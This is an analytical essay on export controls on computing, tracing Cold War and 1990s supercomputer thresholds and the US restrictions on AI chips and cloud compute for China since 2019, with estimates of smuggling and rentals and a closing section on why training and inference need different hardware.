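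China largely lacks the weakness that did most to hold back Soviet computing. Chinese companies compete with one another and with foreign firms, and Lind and Mastanduno describe them as far better than Soviet firms at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. Chinese companies supply 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, for instance, and have helped transform that industry. If domestic failure explains most of the Soviet lag, the Soviet case is weak evidence of what export controls can do to a country without that problem.

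Soviet computers rarely sold even within the Eastern Bloc, according to Galeev and Sastry, and the small production runs kept manufacturers from learning to improve production. Chinese manufacturers, by contrast, have a huge home market and customers abroad, so a Chinese chipmaker that starts with poor yields has a better chance of improving them.

China can also hire experienced staff, whereas the Soviet Union relied on rare defectors such as the American engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant. Chinese firms have recruited from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips. Huawei's research centre for chipmaking equipment employs many former staff of the big foreign toolmakers. These hires bring practical knowledge of running a chip factory that the KGB's stolen plans mostly could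 not provide, because much of it never appears in a blueprint.

Trade gives China the means to retaliate. Trade with the Soviet Union and its allies made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' total trade. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which matter to the chip supply chain. Its trade with the United States grew from $5.2 billion in 1982 to $690.6 billion in 2022, according to Marks. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and several other critical minerals, and has repeatedly restricted their export in response to American controls.

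China does share some of the Soviet Union's disadvantages. A few companies in the United States and allied countries still control the most advanced chip technology, much as a small group of Western countries once controlled computers. Chinese buyers have also repeated a Soviet mistake. Galeev and Sastry note that companies and local governments stockpiled AI chips inefficiently. But Beijing recognises the problem and is trying to make its provinces coordinate.

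The coalition restricting exports to China is weaker than COCOM was. COCOM's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, met often and made decisions that applied to all of them at once. Today the United States negotiates with one government at a time, and South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany each have their own reasons to avoid a dispute with China. Because countries announce controls at different times, Chinese firms have had time to stock up. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could not buy ASML's best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it bought more of the older kind and used them to make Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip.

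## Why were supercomputer export thresholds raised again and again after the Cold War?

COCOM broke up in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. The United States still controlled exports of powerful computers, but it kept raising the performance level above which exporters needed a licence. Between 1996 and 2002, the level for civilian buyers in China rose 27-fold. Officials said the old limits covered machines that nobody could track any more. Some critics in Congress suspected that the government had simply given computer companies what they wanted.

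### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

According to Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, early supercomputer export controls worked until the mid- to late 1980s because the machines were large and rare and needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so a buyer could hardly obtain and run one in secret. The United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their sales. In 1991 they defined a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more, and required special safeguards for sales of such machines. Like today's TPP, MTOPS was calculated from the hardware by a formula and did not measure how well a program ran on it.

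By 1993, chips had improved so much that the definition of a supercomputer also covered engineering workstations. An employee of Silicon Graphics, which made workstations, challenged President Clinton about this when he visited the company. His administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not agree to more than 1,500.

In January 1996 the United States sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, which was mainly Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia. Tier 2 included Latin America, South Korea and much of Southeast Asia. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and the Middle East were in tier 3, and tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a near-total embargo. The table gives the limits in MTOPS, mostly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report to Congress.

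| Announced | Definition of a supercomputer | Licence level, tier 2 | Licence level, tier 3, civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | no tiers yet | no tiers yet |
| 1993 | 1,500 | no tiers yet | no tiers yet |
| October 1995 | – | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | – | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | – | about 30,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | – | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | – | none (merged with tier 1) | 85,000 |
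| January 2002 | – | none | 190,000 |

Military buyers in tier 3 had a lower limit, 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 after the 1999 revision, until the government dropped the separate military limit in 2000. The 190,000 MTOPS level was still in force in January 2006. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that succeeded COCOM, had adopted a new performance measure to replace MTOPS.

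Thresholds rose partly because ordinary computers became faster. A desktop with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS, more than twice the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. By 2004 most new desktops were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Those ratings were several times the 1994 supercomputer threshold, and many of the machines would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 rules.

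But the licence level rose faster than chips improved. If performance doubled every 18 months, the usual rule of thumb at the time, it grew 16-fold in six years, while the licence level rose 27-fold.

### The Stanford argument

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study behind the 1996 rules from Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) had about three months to produce the study, *Building on the Basics*. They argued that controls on computers make sense only if three conditions hold: some problem of great importance to national security requires a powerful computer, some country of concern has the scientists and armed forces to pursue that problem, and the computer has features that let governments keep it out of that country's hands.

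These conditions set a range for the threshold. The lower end is the performance of the most powerful computer that governments can no longer control or that countries of concern already have. A threshold below that point burdens exporters without stopping anyone. The upper end is the least computing power that any of the remaining dangerous applications needs. Controls are useful only while the upper end is above the lower end.

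One study estimated that the lowest enforceable threshold was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and that it would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The study also found that some military research applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS and some battlefield applications, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. On these figures, the lowest enforceable threshold was only 2,000 to 3,000 MTOPS below the research applications, and within about two years the controls would no longer cover them.

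The most powerful uncontrollable machine gets faster with every product cycle, while better algorithms reduce the computing that any given application needs. The gap between the two therefore tends to close, and only new and more demanding applications can reopen it. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, a level already beyond control by 1995.

What makes a machine "uncontrollable" is partly a judgement about cost, since a government could track almost anything if it spent enough. Goodman and colleagues named six features that raise the cost:

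- Size. A small machine is easy to move and needs no special cooling or power supply.
- Age. One manufacturer said that customers removed half of its machines within four years, and a manufacturer may not know where a resold machine has gone.
- Scalability. On some models the owner could add processors by switching the machine off, inserting new boards and restarting it. A buyer could import a small version without a licence and build it up into one that would have needed one.
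- Number of units. A company can follow a dozen machines but not tens of thousands. Companies' estimates of where tracking becomes difficult ran from about 200 to several thousand.
- Dealers. When a manufacturer sells through resellers, no single firm sees the whole route from factory to user.
- Entry price. Below about half a million dollars, many university and corporate departments could buy a machine from their own budgets.

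By one estimate, export controls could no longer contain a mid-range computer about two years after its first sale, once many customers had one and a second-hand market had formed.

### What the auditors objected to

GAO found that the study offered no empirical evidence for this judgement. The study assumed that some machines would leak to countries of concern and that preventing this would cost too much, but it did not estimate the cost. It also did not assess what countries such as China or India could do with the computers, although the departments had asked for this. Goodman replied that the government did not collect enough data. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS when the study called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

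GAO also found very few other places where China or Russia might buy such machines. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad and had to follow American rules. Two of the three Japanese manufacturers said they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and the third gave no usable figures. A German company had made several such sales, but Germany and Japan had similar controls. China's best confirmed machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS, and one American official said Russia had never built a computer better than 2,000. GAO concluded that computers above 2,000 MTOPS were "not readily available" to tier 3 countries from foreign sources without restrictions.

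The Commerce Department answered that foreign availability was a Cold War concept. William Reinsch, who ran its export controls, explained why at a Senate hearing on the day GAO published its report (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). Manufacturers had sold thousands of computers between 1,000 and 5,000 MTOPS and a few thousand more between 5,000 and 10,000. Buyers could order some second-hand machines over the internet, and many allied countries did not enforce American rules on resale. Reinsch thought it made no difference that the machines were American, because the United States could not track them once they were in foreign markets. He thought officials could "still control the high end", which by then meant tens of thousands of MTOPS.

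GAO asked whether China could buy from another supplier, while Commerce asked whether the United States could keep track of its own products. A control can fail for either reason. Commerce had little evidence of leakage, and the agencies could not show GAO any case in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine. But Commerce was right about where the lower thresholds were heading, since by 2004 a limit of 2,000 MTOPS would have covered practically every new desktop computer.

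Reinsch also doubted that powerful computers mattered much for weapons. The United States had built the tanks, aircraft and missiles in its arsenal with computers below 1,000 MTOPS, and he thought good test data and manufacturing skill mattered more. A 1998 Energy Department study, described by GAO, only partly supports his view. It found that a new nuclear state could design simple bombs on personal computers, and that India and Pakistan could now make better use of machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. No workable threshold could have blocked those uses. But the study also found that better computers could help China's nuclear programme considerably, especially under a ban on nuclear tests.

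Goodman's April 1998 follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but had become much weaker. It was hard to find an application that was extremely important, that a country of concern would actually pursue, and that a shortage of controllable computers would severely hold back.

### Fewer licences, and 17 computers in a nuclear laboratory

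The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exports of these machines meanwhile grew from 301 to 3,330, almost all without individual licences. China received 77 between January 1996 and September 1997. Exporters now had to decide whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian or military, often without the intelligence the government had.

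Some exporters made mistakes or made little effort to comply. Unlicensed IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. GAO counted 17 computers, while McLoughlin and Fergusson report 16. The United States had already refused several requests to sell Russia computers for nuclear work. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Washington first insisted that Russia return the machines, but after two years of negotiation Russia instead agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre in the same town.

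A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a military research institute in Changsha, China, after a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold it without a licence. It went back to the United States in November 1997.

Congress responded that autumn with a law that required exporters to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object, and after a sale they had to inspect the machine on site. Inspections could confirm that a computer was where it should be but not how its owner was using it. By January 2002, officials were about 700 inspections behind.

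### Many small machines in place of one large one

All these limits applied to single computers, but a buyer could link many small ones and divide a job among them, which engineers call clustering. If a military laboratory in China had bought twenty computers in 1997, each just under 2,000 MTOPS, none would have reached the licence level even for a military buyer. Together they would have had a theoretical performance of nearly 40,000 MTOPS, more than five times the limit for civilian buyers.

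In practice the laboratory would have got less than that. Ordinary networks were 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the links inside an integrated machine, so clusters did well only on jobs that split into nearly independent pieces, such as image analysis but not weather prediction. Goodman and colleagues therefore based their lower bound on integrated machines and recommended a separate study of networks.

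GAO's second report titled *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled ones into clusters. A House of Representatives committee had reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already doing this. Some proposed also restricting network equipment, but critics answered that it was fairly cheap and that other countries sold it. GAO also objected that MTOPS ignored how fast a computer could fetch data from memory, a complaint now often made about TPP.

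AI inference is easier than training to split across many weaker chips, just as image analysis is easier to split than weather prediction. A limit on each chip's performance therefore restricts inference less than training. BIS's performance density test does not solve this problem, since buyers can still link large numbers of chips that fall below both that limit and the density limit.

The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips, which the administration said would become widely available. But IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reported that only one of ten companies in GAO's survey had such a server, and that Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not gone beyond 16 chips. GAO concluded that the increases "were not adequately justified". Its *Export Controls* review of the decision also found that the administration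 had not fully met the requirements of the 1998 defence law. This case supports the critics better than the 1996 one does, because the government was now decontrolling machines it expected to spread rather than machines that already had.

### Building what they could not buy

India's weather service installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the safeguards attached to it kept other Indian scientists from using it. Indian engineers decided to build their own supercomputers because of these restrictions and the high price of foreign machines. Their PARAM 8600, introduced in 1992, combined 64 processors to reach a peak of 1.5 billion calculations per second. By 1995 more than 30 PARAM systems were in use, some of them in Canada, France, Germany, Russia and Britain.

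India's PARAM machines replaced imported supercomputers but still used commercially available Western processors, Intel's i860 and the transputer, a British chip designed for linking into larger systems. India's contribution was to join the processors together and write the software, for which the government's computing centre employed over a hundred developers. American officials later estimated the performance of PARAM machines at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India would not let them run tests. By then, American machines not subject to export controls had overtaken nearly all such projects. India gained considerable expertise and independence from foreign conditions, but it did not catch up.

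In 2015 the United States refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of the Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world, because it believed China was using such machines in nuclear weapons work. In June 2016 another Chinese supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place in the TOP500 ranking with 93 quadrillion calculations per second, almost three times Tianhe-2's speed. It ran on about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors, though its builders did not say which factory made them.

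The refusal may have added money and urgency to the programme that produced TaihuLight, but the programme already existed. China had been developing that family of processors for years, and an earlier Sunway machine had used them in 2011. TaihuLight was also badly unbalanced. On a benchmark that depends heavily on memory and communication, it reached about 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak and did worse than the older Tianhe-2. China had matched the controlled product in theoretical peak performance, the measure regulators used, but was much weaker in memory and communication.

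### The six factors and an AI chip in 2026

Nvidia's H100 looks hard to control by the standards of 1995. A single card fits in hand luggage. Owners replace their chips after a few years, which supplies a second-hand market, and they can add servers to a cluster as needed. Nvidia has sold millions of AI chips, largely through server makers and distributors. A server with eight H100s has cost roughly $300,000, below the half-million-dollar line. Under the two-year rule, the H100 should have become uncontrollable in about 2024, and reports of smuggling suggest that it has in small quantities.

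The comparison holds better for inference than for training. The Stanford method compared one machine with one application, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips working together. An installation of that size needs its own buildings, cooling and tens of megawatts of electricity, so it is closer to a 1980s supercomputer than to a desktop. Inference can run on much smaller installations, so the 1995 pessimism about export controls applies to it almost unchanged.

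The United States now also controls advanced chips themselves, and its rules reach foreign factories that make them. In the 1990s the builders of PARAM could buy the same kinds of chip that Western manufacturers used, and in 2003 the United States lifted controls on most general-purpose microprocessors for civilian buyers, even in China. A Chinese company that cannot get H100s today has to find a Chinese design and a factory willing to make it, as the builders of TaihuLight did, but AI companies need far more than the 41,000 processors TaihuLight used.

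The number of AI chips China can produce also affects where a sensible threshold lies, and it may matter more than the speed of each chip. On the Stanford method, a limit is too low if it falls below what the restricted country already has. Huawei's Ascend 950 counts as half an H100, which makes its TPP about 7,900, well above the main American threshold of 4,800. A limit of 4,800 can still hurt Chinese AI companies if Huawei cannot supply enough chips to meet their needs. There was a similar case on a smaller scale under the MTOPS rules, when China's best confirmed machines, at about 2,500 MTOPS, were already above the limit of 2,000 for its military buyers, but China built them only in small quantities.

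## How have the chip controls since 2019 changed the computing power Chinese developers can use?

Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips, so Chinese developers still seek foreign ones. Since 2019 they have bought chips before bans took effect, bought weaker chips that stayed legal, smuggled in banned chips, and rented chips in data centres abroad. The United States has restricted these sources one after another, usually well after Chinese companies had come to rely on them.

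### From one company to a whole country

The controls on finished chips began with one buyer in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List and American firms needed a licence to supply it. Huawei could still send its own designs, including its Ascend AI processors, to TSMC in Taiwan. In May and August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to cover those chips, and TSMC stopped deliveries that September. Other Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best products for two more years.

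The October 2022 rules covered all of China. A chip needed a licence if it had both a processing performance of at least 4,800, on the scale BIS now calls TPP, and links to other chips running at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard AI chip, just reached both limits. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Link speed matters most when many chips train one model together, so the slower links had little effect on inference.

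A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test and added a performance density test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The bureau said the two rounds of rules were meant to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. Nvidia could legally export it to China because the rules restricted chips by their arithmetic performance, and the H20's strength was its memory.

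### Reversals since 2025

Until the end of 2024 each new rule was tighter than the last. Since then Washington has changed direction several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence for China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July–August 2025 | Washington lets H20 sales resume and asks for 15 percent of the revenue |
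| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 to China if the government gets 25 percent |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review |
| May 2026 | BIS issues guidance that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| November 2026 | BIS requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule |

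The AI Diffusion Rule was meant to prevent Chinese companies from using third countries to get around the chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) combined wider chip controls with the control on model weights. It sorted countries into three tiers, and the top tier would have had almost free access to advanced chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that American and allied cloud companies need to expand abroad, but each new site is another place from which chips can leak, and the companies choose sites for cheap power and easy permits rather than for security.

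According to Morrison Foerster, dropping the rule left exporters unsure how much of BIS's older guidance still held, since the rule had restated some of it. This led to a dispute over Chinese companies with offices in places like Malaysia. Quartz (2026) reported that some of them might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without a licence. BIS answered that the licence requirement had been in place since 2023.

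The H200 decision, by contrast, reopened a legal route for selling the chip to China in the same month that Congress was growing more interested in restricting cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes this timing and describes the two as "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted. The policy shows some of that tension, since the Federal Register (2026) notice requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers so that forbidden parties cannot use the chips remotely. Few buyers have had the chance to do so. By late November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China and Beijing had withheld approval for a large consignment.

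### Chips bought while they were legal

Legal purchases should be the easiest to count, because sellers record them. By early 2025 suppliers had legally shipped more than a million chips designed to stay within the limits for China, including the H20 and its equivalents from AMD and Intel, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain down to individual factories and data centres.

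An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), so by that measure a million H20s would equal about 150,000 H100s. They would be worth much more for the part of inference that depends on memory.

Chinese companies also bought chips ahead of the rules. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that the largest Chinese internet companies had ordered $1 billion worth of A800s for delivery that year and $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 rule came before the second batch was due. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips from this period, which Amodei described in January 2025 as a mixture of chips that were still legal, chips shipped before a ban, and some that had very probably been smuggled.

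Chinese developers can't buy more of a chip once it is banned, and the ones they already own lose value. At the pace that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-centre chips, a chip bought three years ago has about a quarter of the arithmetic speed of a new one. It still works, though, and a company that moves its newest model to better hardware can use its older chips for smaller jobs.

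### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling differ widely because each method measures a different part of the trade. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on public evidence about a trade that its participants hide.

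Criminal cases are much firmer evidence but cover only the smuggling that investigators have found. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in Texas over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the think tank's median estimate. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York brought a much larger case, charging three people connected with a large American server maker, including one of its co-founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. They put that company's purchases at about $2.5 billion. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that is about 50,000 chips, though the charges do not allege that all of them went to China.

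*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 4 December 2026) gives the highest estimate, based on trade statistics and private sources. It puts the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the electricity they use. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about a million H100s. If many of the chips are newer Blackwells, there would be fewer of them but more computing power in total.

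Part of the evidence on smuggling is a mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it is shipped, so a server built in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia appears as Taiwanese in China's figures and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. The mismatch shows that goods pass through third countries, but this is legal for most servers, so it is not proof of smuggling on its own.

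Prices also suggest that the shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia include servers with AI chips. The value of the shipments divided by the number of units is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far more than an ordinary server costs, even though the average includes cheaper machines without AI chips. The average price jumped in 2026 and rose above that of servers entering the United States.

That is good evidence of a large trade in AI servers, but it supports only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues find about $11 billion or more of this trade in public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, this comes to about 220,000 chips, which would use between a fifth and a third of 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from earlier years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private sources, which outsiders cannot check, and the firm sells the data behind its estimate.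 SemiAnalysis also believes the largest flow is chips re-exported from the United States itself, in which case closing the route through South-East Asia would leave the largest one open.

Even the lowest of these figures would matter for inference. For training, smuggling would weaken the controls slightly if it brought in 140,000 chips in a year, but seriously if the total were a million. But smuggled chips could support frontier training only if a few companies held them in large clusters, and customs data cannot show who ended up with them.

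### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could use chips in other countries without smuggling them. BIS had decided in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The licence rules therefore applied to the chip, not to remote use of it. After October 2022, Chinese companies increasingly rented computing power abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips through foreign cloud companies, in SemiAnalysis's words, and developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres in Malaysia alone.

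Sigrid Wang of the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research estimates that overseas data centres now supply roughly 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *China’s AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs*, Straits Times). Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that these data centres would offer Chinese firms about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

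If the 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms use abroad are 30 percent of their total, they have about 3.3 million, of which 2.3 million are inside China. Their compute abroad was expected to grow by 1.8 million during 2027, more than half of that total. These comparisons are rough, because the two figures come from different analysts who may not count in the same way. Renting was probably the fastest-growing source of foreign compute. It was also lawful, so companies could plan around it and borrow against it in a way that smugglers' customers cannot.

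### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, before public comment. The rule requires a licence to supply the chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will pass the limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers, but it does not declare that renting is an export. BIS reviews applications case by case, so approval remains possible.

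That limit of about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers, rules out frontier training but allows a fair amount of inference. A model with a trillion weights stored at 8 bits each needs about a terabyte of memory, so it fits on two of these servers. A data centre just under the limit could therefore run about 47 copies of the model, each answering many users at once.

Several provisions stop the simplest ways round the limit:

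- The total covers linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a unified whole.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after it has its chips needs a licence for the change of use, even if it was not a party to the original sale.
- An American-origin chip stays under control inside a foreign-made machine, however small its share of the value.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

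The threat in the last provision is mainly to an operator's future chip supply. BIS cannot remove servers from a building in Johor, but an operator that expects to need Nvidia's next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements "contestable", and companies can comment on the whole rule until 19 January.

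Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers more likely than most to let chips leak. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower standing in the American control system. Other provisions deal with factories that make chips for foreign designers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that, unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

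The BIS rule is aimed at both training and running advanced models, but it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large systems of this kind. An operator who relies on the exemption has to know what the rented chips are doing. The supervisors of supercomputers sold to Russia in the early 1990s found it hard to know how those machines were being used.

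Small, separate rentals may be the larger gap. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected data centres, or 14,000 in total. It could not train one large model efficiently across them, but it could serve different users from different sites. BIS might argue that spreading work across the sites links them, and the definition does mention digital links. Regulators faced the same problem with clusters in the 1990s.

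Chips in the United States are another exception. Chinese companies may still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. They expect more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control law.

### What Chinese companies say it will cost

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access to advanced computing could slow development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Companies sometimes blame outside events for delays they would have had anyway, and Chinese companies would like Washington to reconsider the controls. But both men were giving shareholders unwelcome news,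 so they also had some reason not to exaggerate.

Lenders and suppliers reacted as quickly. Kok and colleagues found that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre meant to serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. According to Nanos and colleagues, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a 5 December news summary by AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

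All this happened within three weeks, while existing customers could still use the chips they were renting. So far the rule has mostly taken away capacity that Chinese companies expected to have in 2027. How much they lose in February depends on how many licences BIS grants, and there is no record yet to judge by.

Some of the tightening came before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that by 9 November Nvidia was already holding its cloud partners to a 51 percent quota of non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee on national security and export compliance. A supplier that polices its own customers may reduce leaks more than a rule that depends on proving what an exporter knew.

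### Less compute at a higher price

Black-market prices are the best evidence that the controls limit how many chips Chinese buyers can get. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, a smuggled chip would cost little more than a legal one. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that a rack of eight Nvidia B200s sold in China for about $489,000, roughly 50% more than in the United States. In November 2026 Downing put the black-market price of a rack of the newer B300s at $2.8 million. If that rack also holds eight chips, it costs more than five times as much and is only somewhat better. Worldwide demand for AI chips also rose over that period, so the controls do not explain all of the increase. Still, a buyer paying these prices gets far fewer chips for its money than an American competitor.

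Chinese chips have not made up for the restricted supply. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank's investment bank, says that SMIC's factories are running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. He expects Chinese developers to release new models much more slowly. He thinks the shortage will hurt start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax more than Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, which invested early in their own data centres and hardware. The start-ups would have to rent from companies that compete with them.

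Most of the evidence against the controls concerns how long they took to reach this point. Nvidia still had 55 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, by Wang's estimate, three years after the first ban. Smugglers may have brought in a million chips or more, and legal compute rentals were on course to nearly triple in a year. For most of that time, the controls seem to have made Chinese compute more expensive and less convenient, and pushed some of it abroad, without stopping its growth. Analysts in Singapore and China also expect the latest rule to speed up China's work on its own chips. Tan Kong Yam, an economist at Nanyang Technological University, says China has learned that it cannot depend on the goodwill of American executives.

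These judgements are compatible because they concern different years. No one has measured how much compute Chinese firms would have had without the controls, so the size of the loss remains a guess. The companies' willingness to pay several times the normal price suggests that the loss was large by late 2026.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the November rule by moving training onto chips inside China and running inference overseas. This is the opposite of the division many people assume, with foreign chips used for training and Chinese chips for inference. Large training runs abroad are now hard to license and easy to notice, while a small inference site can stay below the limit. If developers do make this shift, the foreign chips already in China would go to training, and the rule would put less pressure on inference than its wording suggests.

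## Why can a chip that is poor for training be good for inference?

Training and inference strain different parts of the hardware, so developers can train on one set of chips and serve users from another. Large training runs need fast arithmetic, fast links among tens of thousands of chips, and equipment and software that keep working for months. Writing out a model's answers depends mostly on how fast a chip can read its memory. The American rules set limits on arithmetic and links for years before they set limits on memory, and Nvidia designed the H20 around that gap.

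### What a large training run needs

In training, thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) pass through the same weights together, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in thousands of operations. Memory can usually supply the weights fast enough, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast training runs.

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 trillion trillion operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would finish in about 18 days, while ten thousand H20s at the same utilization would take four months.

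The chips must also exchange their adjustments after every step, and they sit idle waiting for one another. Epoch AI notes that this overhead grows with the number of chips. Good engineering can recover some of the loss. DeepSeek said it trained V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, whose links run at less than half the speed of the H100's. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit software techniques with making up for the slower links.

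Reliability also matters more as the number of chips grows. Suppose a chip fails once every five years on average. A company that serves a model from eight chips would see a failure about every seven months. A training run on 20,000 chips would see about 11 a day, and each could halt the whole run until engineers restart it from the last saved copy. Immature software causes the same kind of trouble, because a minor fault on one server can stop thousands of others.

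### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Prefill resembles training in that the chips already have the whole token sequence, so they can process all its tokens in parallel and use each weight many times after reading it once. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100. While processing prompts of about 4,000 tokens, the chip used about 3 percent of its memory bandwidth and more than 70 percent of its peak arithmetic throughput.

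Decode must generate tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. For each token, the chips must read the model's weights from memory and use each weight once. They also read the KV cache, a stored record of the earlier tokens that saves recomputing them. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), decoding for one user takes only one or two operations per byte read, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

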